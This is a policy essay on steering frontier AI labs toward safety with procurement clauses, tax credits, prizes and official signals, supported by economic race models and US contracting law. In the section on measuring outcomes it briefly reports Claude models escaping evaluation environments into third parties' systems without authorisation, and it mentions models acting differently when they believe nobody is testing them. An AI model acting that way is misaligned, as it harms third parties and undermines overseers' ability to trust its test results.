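# Steering AI Labs Towards Safety Through Purchasing, Funding, Prizes and Signals

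## The tools other than binding rules, and what counts as a safety result

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The abilities that make these models useful for writing software or doing research also make them useful for breaking into computer networks, and possibly for making biological or chemical weapons. Labs try to reduce these risks with safety practices such as testing a model before release, guarding its files against theft, or paying an outside auditor to check the company's controls. These practices take staff, computing power and time, so a lab competing with others has reasons to skimp on them.

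A government that wants labs to do more on safety can pass a binding rule. This is a legal duty backed by a penalty, and it applies whether or not a lab wants anything from the government. The government can also buy AI only on certain terms, attach conditions to public money, award prizes, or announce what it wants and hint at what may follow. A lab can turn down any of these without breaking the law, but it gives up a contract, a subsidy, an honour or some official goodwill.

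### Four tools

Purchasing terms are the conditions a government sets when it buys goods or services, a process called procurement. Some set an eligibility floor, which a supplier must meet to be considered. Others express an evaluation preference, which is optional but improves a bidder's chances if met. An agency that refused to buy any model without outside test results would be setting a floor. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) proposes a preference, in which members of an "AI Safety Charter" would get priority in federal procurement. A lab with no interest in government customers can ignore either kind of term, unlike a law.

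Conditional funding covers grants, tax credits, loans and computing time that a recipient gets only by meeting stated terms. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose a tax credit for labs' safety research. A lab that doesn't claim the credit takes on no new obligations.

Prizes reward a result after someone has achieved it, so the government does not have to predict who will succeed or how. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, on condition that the winners publish some of their safety practices or tools. Labs that do not compete face no penalty.

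Directional signals are official statements, plans, pledges or threats that show what a government wants without requiring it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI is "super intelligence"). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

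### When a lab cannot afford to refuse

A voluntary framework can still put commercial pressure on a lab. The executive order on advanced AI that Trump issued in June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes the order's statement that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. A note from the law firm Steptoe, *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*, lists less regulatory scrutiny and faster government purchasing as possible benefits for participants. A lab may therefore lawfully refuse, but it may then wait longer than its rivals for federal contracts.

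Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned of a different problem in WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026), that officials could use the arrangement against companies that have quarrelled with the administration. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's blueprint for binding federal standards, goes further and describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." If that is accurate, labs already face something close to licensing, without the published criteria one would expect in a licensing law.

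The accord also came with a warning that sounds like a binding rule, although the companies had signed only a pledge. In October the administration's AI task force told labs to report incidents and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

A useful test of any tool is therefore what a lab would lose by refusing it, and whether the lab could do without that. Federal contract terms can act as hidden mandates for a firm that depends on government business, but a medal seems very unlikely to have that effect.

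### The laws alongside

Several binding rules already cover some of the same companies. The EU's AI Act backs its duties with fines tied to company revenue, and a Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet them. In the United States, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of labs' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). China requires companies to register many public-facing generative AI services with its internet regulator.

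All this makes it hard to credit anything to the softer tools. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). In December the accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. If a lab now hires one, the reason may be the accord, the Illinois law, or a wish to look responsible while Congress decides what to do, since labs hope to shape the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal OpenAI published in June to write the state rules into federal law and then override the states.

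### From promise to harm

Arguments about these tools tend to confuse what a company said with whether anyone is safer. There are four steps from one to the other: a lab makes a promise, it adopts a practice, someone measures a change in how its models behave, and harm in the world goes down. Only the last two are safety outcomes, and a lab can achieve any one step without achieving the next.

The accord has reached the first step and now has dates for the second. Its signatories promised four layers: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting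 by then. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A lab could therefore meet the December deadline before its auditor has examined anything.

Evidence for the third step would be a signatory's models trying less often, in tests, to get into systems they have no permission to use. The companies have accepted that aim, and the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes their commitment to controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." Evidence for the fourth step could come from counting real incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into third parties' systems without authorisation, and Mascellino adds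 that OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. Awkwardly, all of these incidents began in testing, which is itself a safety practice.

Promises, test scores and incident counts can all mislead as evidence of safety. Companies can drop their promises. OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to its safety team but, by Arbel's account, left the team with 1% to 2%. Scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable in general, so a score may improve without any safety work. Incident counts depend on who has to report incidents, so a new disclosure requirement can raise the count even in a year when fewer happened.

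### The case for rewards, and its downside

Arbel makes a general argument for rewards under the name "catalytic regulation". The first reason is political. US policymakers see AI as a contest with China, and industry lobbies hard against mandates, but a tax credit doesn't require senators to vote to restrict American companies. The second is that nobody knows quite what to mandate. Arbel thinks some requirements are already sensible, such as not releasing models that can help make biological weapons, but sees no AI equivalent yet of the three-point seat belt, and paying for research is a way to look for one. Rewards would also strengthen the people inside labs who already care about safety and who know things that regulators do not. Finally, Arbel sees "positive expected value, with little downside" in rewards because they are cheap and don't interfere with other measures, so even a modest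 success would be worth having.

The political part of Arbel's argument, written in April 2026, has only partly held up. By early June the Illinois legislature had passed its audit requirement with broad support, and ARI counts Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the developers that have since published blueprints for federal legislation. Arbel was more accurate about Congress and the White House, since the administration got only a pledge from the labs in September.

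A better argument against mandates is that officials don't know what to require, but this counts against rewards too. An official who cannot define a safe model will also struggle to decide which model earns the credit. Arbel proposes audits and a certification standard that officials would revise once or twice a year. That seems reasonable, but a legislature could add both to a mandate. A law can also require labs to provide information and let them choose the technique, as the state laws largely do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) treats gathering information as the first job of regulation. It lists 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study AI risks, and warns that industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay action.

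Arbel's argument about culture relies on the example of Volvo, which gave away the three-point belt in 1959, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new American cars. No government programme was involved, and Volvo was betting that buyers cared about safety. The case shows that a firm can improve safety before the law requires it, but it is weak evidence that a credit or a medal would lead a firm to do so.

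Whether there is "little downside" depends on the reward. The obvious danger of a research subsidy is waste. A lab may bill the government for work it would have done anyway, in which case the subsidy has no additionality, meaning it produces no extra research. Or the lab may relabel ordinary capability research as safety research. Arbel replies that labs already have enough incentive to build capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. That may be right, but relabelling research does not require an elaborate scheme.

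Which lab gets the money can also matter. In the model in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a subsidy should typically go to the more careful of two competitors if the other thinks disaster is almost impossible. When the two differ less, the right choice is unclear, and subsidising the less careful one is sometimes better.

Legislators should worry about rewards other than money. Arbel's charter would offer members "streamlined regulatory compliance" and priority in procurement, so the government would be rewarding safety partly with reduced oversight. That could be a bad trade if the charter's entry test were weak. A voluntary programme may also reduce the pressure on politicians to legislate. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Trump's AI adviser,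 David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The accord leaves room for later laws, and there is no good evidence yet that it has blocked one.

The wider scheme would also punish developers as well as reward them. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) included penalties for non-compliance, and Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers.

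### Standards, incentives and evidence

A reward may do little if nobody has settled what it is for or can check whether a lab has earned it. Miles Brundage's June 2025 post, *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, proposes a scheme based on this point. He argues that frontier AI needs standards, meaning a detailed and agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough. Labs need incentives to follow those standards, and outsiders need evidence that they do, which might come from published information, external assessment or protected whistleblowers.

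Purchasing terms, funding, prizes and signals are all incentives. Brundage prefers federal fines on labs that violate a specific set of standards, with some encouragement to report mistakes honestly. But the scheme also allows other "demand signals", including government procurement, insurers' criteria and investors' checks. Brundage would like several at once, because a company that is not deterred by a higher insurance premium may still fear a lawsuit. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a financial perspective. It calls for standardised disclosures about AI systems, so that insurers and buyers have something to price, and does not claim that markets alone can protect the public.

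By this scheme the accord looks weak. Each company will have its own "minimum internal standards". The incentive is to win presidential favour or avoid disfavour. The evidence will come from auditors whom the labs hire. The evidence matters most for a government buyer, because Brundage and co-authors (2026) concluded that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. An agency that asks suppliers to follow best practice may be buying an assurance it cannot check.

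### The lab that stays out

Labs choose whether to pursue a reward, and those that do will often be the ones already close to meeting its terms. For many policies, partial uptake is acceptable. A subsidy that persuades most homeowners to insulate their houses still saves most of the energy, but one careless lab might be enough to cause a catastrophe with an AI model. ARI therefore wants binding minimum standards for every developer above a certain size, with government examiners to check compliance and a floor that regulators cannot lower from one cycle to the next. It objects that under self-regulation, "developers can revise their own safety commitments at will." Arbel partly agrees, conceding that positive incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard.

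Purchasing terms and tax credits can also reach some of the least careful labs, including some that a mandate would miss. A mandate covers only labs that are within the jurisdiction and meet the legal definition. ARI's definition requires at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and $100 million a year in training costs, and ARI warns that more efficient methods may let cheaper models match the frontier. A foreign developer may care more about American customers than about American law, so Arbel also wants tax credits for people who buy certified systems, wherever the systems come from. A government purchasing term will affect a careless lab that depends on government contracts, though a lab that sells only to the public can ignore it.

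## When a reward makes a lab safer: the economic models

The size of the reward needed to change a lab's behaviour depends on what the lab would do without it. A lab divides its chips and researchers between making its models more capable and making them safer. It keeps most of the income from a more capable model but only part of the benefit of a safer one, since much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a typical market failure that is worse when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

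Suppose one more dollar of safety work would prevent $3 of expected harm, and the lab would bear a fifth of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers. The work would save the lab only 60 cents, so the lab wouldn't do it. The government would have to pay at least 40 cents of the dollar for the lab to break even. In practice, officials don't know how much of the harm the lab would bear, and its rivals will react to whatever it does.

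### What a tax credit buys

Suppose a lab spends $100m a year on safety and raises this to $115m when the government introduces a 20% tax credit. The government refunds 20% of the full $115m, or $23m, and gets $15m of extra safety work. The lab's own bill falls from $100m to $92m, and it may well spend the $8m it saves on chips for training larger models.

The $15m of new safety research is the credit's additionality. Additionality is expensive when a credit covers total spending, because the government also pays for work the lab would have done anyway. The lab would have to raise its spending to $125m before the government got a dollar of new work for each dollar of credit. The credit could still be worthwhile, because $15m of safety research could prevent far more than $23m of harm.

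A credit on the increase alone would cost only $3m if the lab responded in the same way, which it might, since it would still save 20 cents on each extra dollar. But officials have to choose a baseline to measure the increase from. If they use the lab's average spending over the previous three years, an extra dollar this year earns 20 cents now but cuts the credit by about 7 cents in each of the next three years, so the lab gains little more than an interest-free loan. Fixing the baseline at one year's spending avoids that problem, but if the lab grows fast, the credit soon covers nearly all eligible spending.

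Under either design, the government doesn't know what the lab would have done anyway. If the lab had already planned to spend $110m because its models were getting more dangerous, only $5m of the work is new. The government then pays $4.60 for each new dollar under the full credit and 60 cents under the credit on the increase.

Safety spending also overlaps with ordinary product development. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the two are hard to separate, and that fierce competition should on its own produce considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident. A chatbot that insults customers loses sales, so a credit for making it polite would lead to very little extra work. The same article argues that labs neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks, where a credit would probably add more. Any real credit, including the one Eyal-Cohen and Arbel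 propose, therefore needs a definition of safety research that excludes work such as making chatbots polite.

### What a lab will pay to win a contract

Suppose a government contract would bring a lab $40m in profit, and meeting the buyer's safety terms raises the lab's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. Meeting the terms is then worth $10m to the lab (25% of $40m), so it should spend at most that much on complying. If complying would delay a release and lose the lab $15m in sales, it will bid without meeting the terms.

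Here, competition between labs helps the government. If only one of two evenly matched bidders complies, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%. If both comply, each has a 50% chance again. Each lab gains 25 percentage points by complying, whatever the other does, so the government may get two compliant labs while awarding only one contract. Both labs will then have paid to comply without improving their chances, and will probably try to recover some of the cost in their bids.

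An eligibility floor gives a stronger incentive, because a lab that fails to meet it has no chance of winning. A lab with an even chance of winning would spend up to $20m to stay in the competition, while each of five equal bidders would spend up to $8m. These limits rise if the same compliance work counts towards several contracts, so agencies have a good reason to agree on common terms.

### Cheaper computing power

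A subsidy to one lab changes what the others do, and several economists have built models of an AI race to work out how. The compute-pricing model mentioned in the previous section comes from Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Each lab buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race equals its share of the labs' combined performance. Its safety is

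safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

and its performance grows with the compute it spends on performance, raised to the power β. Safety here means the odds against that lab causing a disaster, so a value of 4 is an 80% chance of no disaster. A is a constant, and α and β describe how well each kind of work scales with compute. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as it gets more capable.

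If computing power becomes cheaper for everyone and each lab doubles its compute while keeping the same split, safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds against disaster improve by 19% if θ is 0.5 and worsen by 16% if θ is 1.5. A general subsidy for computing power makes the race more dangerous when θ is above α/β, which is 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues had little research on how safety scales with compute, so they solved the model for a range of values of θ.

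The value of θ also affects which of two unequal labs should get help. In one set of calculations, one lab is twice as productive as the other, and the subsidy halves the price of compute for the lab that receives it. When θ is low and any lab can cause the disaster, subsidising the laggard is generally better than subsidising the leader, because a lab that has fallen far behind will cut corners to compete. When θ is higher, subsidising the laggard reduces safety because it closes the gap and pushes both labs to cut corners. The subsidy should then go to the leader, which can compete less hard when it is further ahead. At the highest values of θ, it is best to subsidise neither lab.

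A big enough subsidy to a single lab always works in the model, but it does so by in effect creating a monopoly: rivals can no longer compete, so the lab can be careful without falling behind. Jensen and colleagues concede that the subsidy may fail if the lab wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake. All of these results are numerical. The team checked each claim at many combinations of values, but a claim could fail at an untested combination. In the model, each lab also makes a single choice and knows its rivals' abilities, whereas real labs can watch each other and adjust.

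*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a follow-up from the same team, summarises an unpublished comparison of subsidies with conditions. In that comparison, paying only for safety research works better than giving labs compute to use as they like. Subsidising all of a lab's spending can work much better still, if an auditor certifies that the lab's plans meet a safety threshold. So can penalising labs that fail the audit. The lab must meet the threshold with the subsidy taken into account, so it cannot qualify on a reputation for care and then use the money to race. Both policies require an auditor who can tell how safe the lab's plans would make its models. Brundage and co-authors found that outsiders cannot yet do this reliably.

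The effect of extra resources also depends on the number of labs. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks). Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at a critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety because firms can work on both speed and safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In a crowded market, firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, since a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. A government would need to know which situation its labs were in to predict the effect of a general grant.

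### Safer technology, faster race

A subsidy that produces good safety research may still lose part of its effect, because labs that feel safer may speed up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing as AI systems come to automate AI research. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stood to gain. Gan sets the risk of catastrophe at 75% when the labs put half their compute into capability research, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

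If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept to their old speed, the risk would fall to 63%. In the model, the labs instead raise capability research to 61% of their compute, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancelled 26% to 34% of the safety gain. Faster research also offsets part of the gain if every lab has to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%. The risk then falls to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also set the pace of research.

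The explanation lies in what a lab gains from arriving early. A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the accumulated hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of a month's lead and π the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. With three labs and Gan's other values this comes to 8.3% a month, and 7.5 points of that come from the contest for the prize. A joint decision by all three labs would require only 0.25%. A credit for safety research does nothing about the prize, so most of the reason to hurry remains.

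The offset is probably real but smaller than the model suggests. Gan chose the value of κ to make the labs race at 50%, so the dominance of the contest is partly a result of that choice. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the required reduction in hazard drops from 8.3% to 1.7%. The labs in the model also ignore revenue from customers. When safety takes 25% of the compute, they put the other 75% into research and stop serving customers altogether, which a company that needs revenue would not do.

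*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related result with two firms and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. In one version of the model, both firms may still race even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as they can develop AI. This suggests that research subsidies alone may not prevent a race.

In Gan's model, if one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals reduce their capability research only from 50% to 35% of compute. The industry then gets 27% of the risk reduction it would get if all three slowed down. A reward for restraint that only one lab accepted would therefore achieve about a quarter of the benefit of one that all three accepted.

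### Labs and the companies that build on them

A subsidy can also go to the wrong company. Labs sell access to their models to other firms, which adapt them, and both the lab and these firms may do safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves money but sometimes gives bad legal advice, which damages the agency's reputation. The lab can train the model to avoid giving bad advice to any agency's customers, and each agency can add some training of its own.

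In the model each agency has a target level of safety and tops up whatever the lab supplies until it gets there. The target is proportional to

(penalty for accidents ÷ price of safety data)^(1/(1 + k))

where k describes how quickly accidents become rarer as the training data grows. If k is 0.5, a 20% subsidy on safety data raises the target by 16%, close to the response in the tax-credit example. A fine that made accidents 25% more costly would raise it by exactly the same amount, since only the ratio matters. The agency pays for the fine and the taxpayer pays for the subsidy.

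An audit that enforces a minimum level forces the agencies to do more if the minimum is above the target, and has no effect if it is below. Tsoy warns that strict audits and heavy fines reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or even drive the lab out of the market. Subsidies avoid this but need public money.

They can also fail to add any safety. Suppose that the agencies want 100 units of safety. The lab supplies 60 and they add 40. If a subsidy persuades the lab to supply 80, the agencies add only 20 and their customers are no safer than before. To raise the total, the government should subsidise the agencies, or pay the lab enough that it supplies more than 100 units by itself. There is still some case for subsidising labs, because the fees they can negotiate may not cover the full value of their safety work.

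Tsoy's model covers fairly minor errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. It assumes that enforcement is perfect and that safety training does not reduce an AI system's performance, so it lacks the trade-off behind the results of Jensen and colleagues. It is a reasonable guide to chatbots that give bad advice, but it could be badly wrong about an AI system that might help someone build a weapon.

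*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies mandatory minimum standards. Its results are relevant to purchasing too, since contract terms can act as hidden mandates. In the paper's model, a lab builds a general-purpose system, and then a specialist company adapts it and can make it safer. Safer products bring in more revenue, which the two companies share. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

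In the simplest version, the companies split revenue evenly and the other constants equal one. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. If the government imposes a minimum of 0.4 on the specialist alone, which the product already exceeds, the lab can add nothing, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.4 by itself to sell the product at all. The lab's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, the specialist's drops from 0.1875 to 0.04, and the product becomes a fifth less safe. Here, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, until it becomes so strict that the companies give up on the product.

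Standards for both companies work much better. If the lab has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to bring the product up to 1, safety doubles and each company makes 0.25, more than it made without any rule. Each had been holding back because the other would take half the revenue from its extra work. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy finds no backfiring, and the disagreement is over what happens when the lab does less. Tsoy's travel agencies make up the shortfall even without a rule, because each extra unit of safety costs them the same, so a weak minimum gives the lab no new reason to do less. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, each extra unit costs the specialist more than the last, and it would leave the shortfall in the product unless a rule forced it to act. The second case seems closer to frontier risks, since a hospital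 that builds on a lab's model probably can't cheaply remove the model's ability to plan a cyberattack. A government that set safety terms only for its contractors could therefore let the labs behind them do less. The danger is smaller if the lab sells the same model to many other customers, because it would lose sales by making the model less safe for all of them.

### Rewards against punishments

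*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with punishments in a race between teams. In each round, teams choose between safe development, which costs them something, and unsafe development, which is faster. A team that wins by unsafe development may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most, so the results don't depend on anyone calculating carefully.

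If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the outcome depends on the probability that it ends in disaster. Above 78%, teams learn to be safe without any help. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if everyone were safe, but they drift into unsafe development. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk even for the group as a whole. Incentives are useful only in the middle range.

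In this model, a punishment slows down an unsafe rival and a reward speeds up a safe one. Giving either also slows down the team that gives it. When risk is in the middle range, punishment is usually at least as effective. Rewards do better only when they are large and speed up the recipient much more than they slow the giver. When risk is low, though, effective punishment discourages risk-taking that would have benefited everyone, and rewards don't. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows the risk, and that strong sanctions may suit technologies whose risk is clearly high.

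This supports Arbel's view that rewards have little downside, but it assumes that a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. If bystanders could die too, speed would be worth the risk in fewer cases and over-punishment would be less of a worry. The model also leaves out government. Rewards come from competitors, and teams that accept rewards without giving any do better than the givers, so givers remain rare. A state could solve that problem by funding the rewards itself. The closest equivalent to the model's reward would be extra computing power for labs that behave safely. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this line of research, is more cautious and says that simple rewards or sanctions cannot fully solve the problem while data on the risk is scarce.

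*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models largely focus on winner-takes-all races, and that AI development need not be one. If customers switch between several good AI systems, second place pays well and a lab has less reason to neglect safety. A modest reward might then be enough to make the lab safer.

One experiment suggests that people in a race don't respond to incentives as smoothly as the formulas imply. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online race in pairs. Unsafe moves earned more and brought faster progress, but they raised the chance that a winner would lose the whole payoff. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should have made cautious play the best strategy for perfectly rational players, but participants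 made unsafe moves about equally often at both levels. They were more likely to make them after their rival had and, less clearly, when they had fallen behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so they need confirming.

AI executives may behave differently from paid online participants. But if executives also focus more on their rivals than on their own risks, a modest credit would achieve less than the formulas predict. A reward might have more effect if labs could see their rivals earning it.

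### Paying for what can be measured

The models so far treat safety as a single quantity, but a lab's safety work has many parts and a government can measure only some of them. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the case of a worker with two tasks whose employer can measure the results of only one. A bonus for the measurable task leads the worker to spend more time on it and less on the other. If the employer needs both, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus. Their example is a teacher who, given a bonus for test scores, neglects students' curiosity and creative thinking.

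In a simple example, a lab has 100 safety researchers. Half try to raise the model's score on a benchmark of how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. The other half look for signs that the model behaves differently when it believes nobody is testing it, which is much harder to score. Each kind of work has diminishing returns, and its value grows as the square root of the number of researchers. A government reward then makes benchmark work 50% more valuable to the lab. The lab now does best with 69 people on the benchmark and 31 on hidden behaviour. Its score improves and its safety budget is unchanged, but it has cut its work on the harder problem by more than a third.

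The distortion is smaller if the lab hires new people for the benchmark instead of moving existing staff, or if benchmark work makes the other research easier. The case for a fixed payment also holds only if the worker would do some of both tasks without a bonus. Many safety researchers probably would, but a lab that cared only about money would take the fixed payment and do neither.

A government could instead pay for inputs, such as researchers' salaries, so that both kinds of work earn the same reward. But the lab could then again relabel capability research as safety research. Paying for results encourages the lab to manipulate the number used to measure them, as some Chinese local officials seem to have done when given targets for accidental deaths.

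Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing the work so that hard-to-measure tasks go to people who receive no bonus. For AI, this could mean rewarding labs for test results while funding open-ended research at universities or a public institute. Those researchers would need good access to the labs' models, and a government could make that access a condition of the reward.

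## How government purchasing terms reach AI labs

Officials who want to influence a lab through purchasing first turn a policy into a contract clause. The winning bidder promises to comply and passes the clause on to its own suppliers. A company that lies about complying can be taken to court. The most developed American example for AI is about political bias, but a safety requirement could follow the same steps.

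### From an order to a clause

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directed agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order applied to agencies and did not by itself put any duty on labs. Agencies were also to make vendors pay "decommissioning costs" if a model broke the terms (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025, *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment*).

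That December, the White House budget office turned the order into instructions for buyers. Its director set these out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies to include terms on the two principles in every new solicitation for a language model. Agencies must also ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and a model card or similar document, which typically summarises how the developer trained and tested the model.

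The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) is a letter to contracting officers with a clause for them to insert in contracts. The clause requires contractors to test their systems for bias, fix at their own expense any bias the government identifies, and check every year that the systems still comply. If a contractor fails to correct a problem in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

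A few of the terms relate more directly to safety. The contractor must give notice before it changes its safety policies in ways likely to affect the government's outputs. If asked, it must also describe its red-teaming, in which testers attack a model before release to find weaknesses. But the clause doesn't require a model to pass any test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon.

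The letter makes compliance with the clause an eligibility floor. It also tells officials to include evaluation criteria on "responsible AI and risk mitigation capability", which can work as a preference. Those criteria can decide the contract if they carry ten points out of a hundred and two bidders are within five points of each other on everything else.

### Promises down the supply chain

Agencies often get their AI from resellers, cloud companies or software firms that build on a lab's model. The Energy clause therefore applies to subcontractors "at all tiers". Suppose a consultancy builds a document-search tool for the department with a lab's model rented through a cloud company. The consultancy signs the clause and must include it in its contract with the cloud company, which must include it in its contract with the lab.

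The lab may not agree to this. A consultancy that spends $2m a year on a model is a minor customer and can't easily dictate terms to the lab. Vought concedes in his memo that what an agency can find out through a reseller will depend on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate".

The consultancy still has a strong reason to press the lab, because the consultancy makes the promises to the government. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, points out that a contractor can face liability under the False Claims Act if a supplier's failure makes a material certification false. The Act lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and it lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so signing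 without checking is risky. Contractors may therefore ask labs for incident reports or cooperation with audits even when no clause requires them to.

A false statement counts under the Act only if it is material, meaning roughly that it matters to the government's decision to pay. Under the Energy clause, both sides agree that compliance is material. This helps the government, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label isn't enough by itself to make a requirement material. If an agency knows about a violation and pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that tolerates a non-compliant model therefore makes it harder to punish the contractor later.

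The wording of the promise also affects what a court can enforce. Under the Energy clause, the contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs. It would be hard to prove that warranty false, and much easier to prove that a contractor had reported a yearly check it never carried out. A safety clause would probably work best if it named specific tests and records, though it would then cover safety practices rather than outcomes.

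### Three routes to a requirement

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes three routes by which a voluntary AI framework could become a condition of selling to the government. The most formal is a statute about what agencies may buy. For example, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, and other large customers began asking for the same documents. Many vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product for all customers than to maintain a separate federal version.

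The executive branch can also act without Congress, as it did on "unbiased AI". A president signs an order and the budget office issues a memo. Officials can then amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, or authorise departures from it until the formal amendments are complete.

The third route needs no general rule. An agency can give credit when it evaluates bids to labs that have taken part in a voluntary scheme, such as the model review in Trump's June 2026 order. A contracting officer can consider participation when judging whether a bidder is fit to hold the contract, and a large contractor can require it of suppliers. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this, because the evidence would be spread across thousands of solicitations and private contracts.

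Tillipman argues that a preference is often more powerful at first than a minimum requirement, because it changes what bidders do before anyone announces a mandate. The preference can then easily become a requirement. Once most serious bidders have a credential, an agency loses little competition by requiring it, and the firms that have already paid for it have no reason to object.

Two cybersecurity programmes followed roughly this path. FedRAMP, which checks the security of cloud services, began in 2011 as budget-office guidance to agencies on approving those services. It soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers defence contractors, grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive but unclassified information. Contractors' objections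 narrowed the programme and delayed it for years, and the Pentagon began phasing it into contracts only in November 2025.

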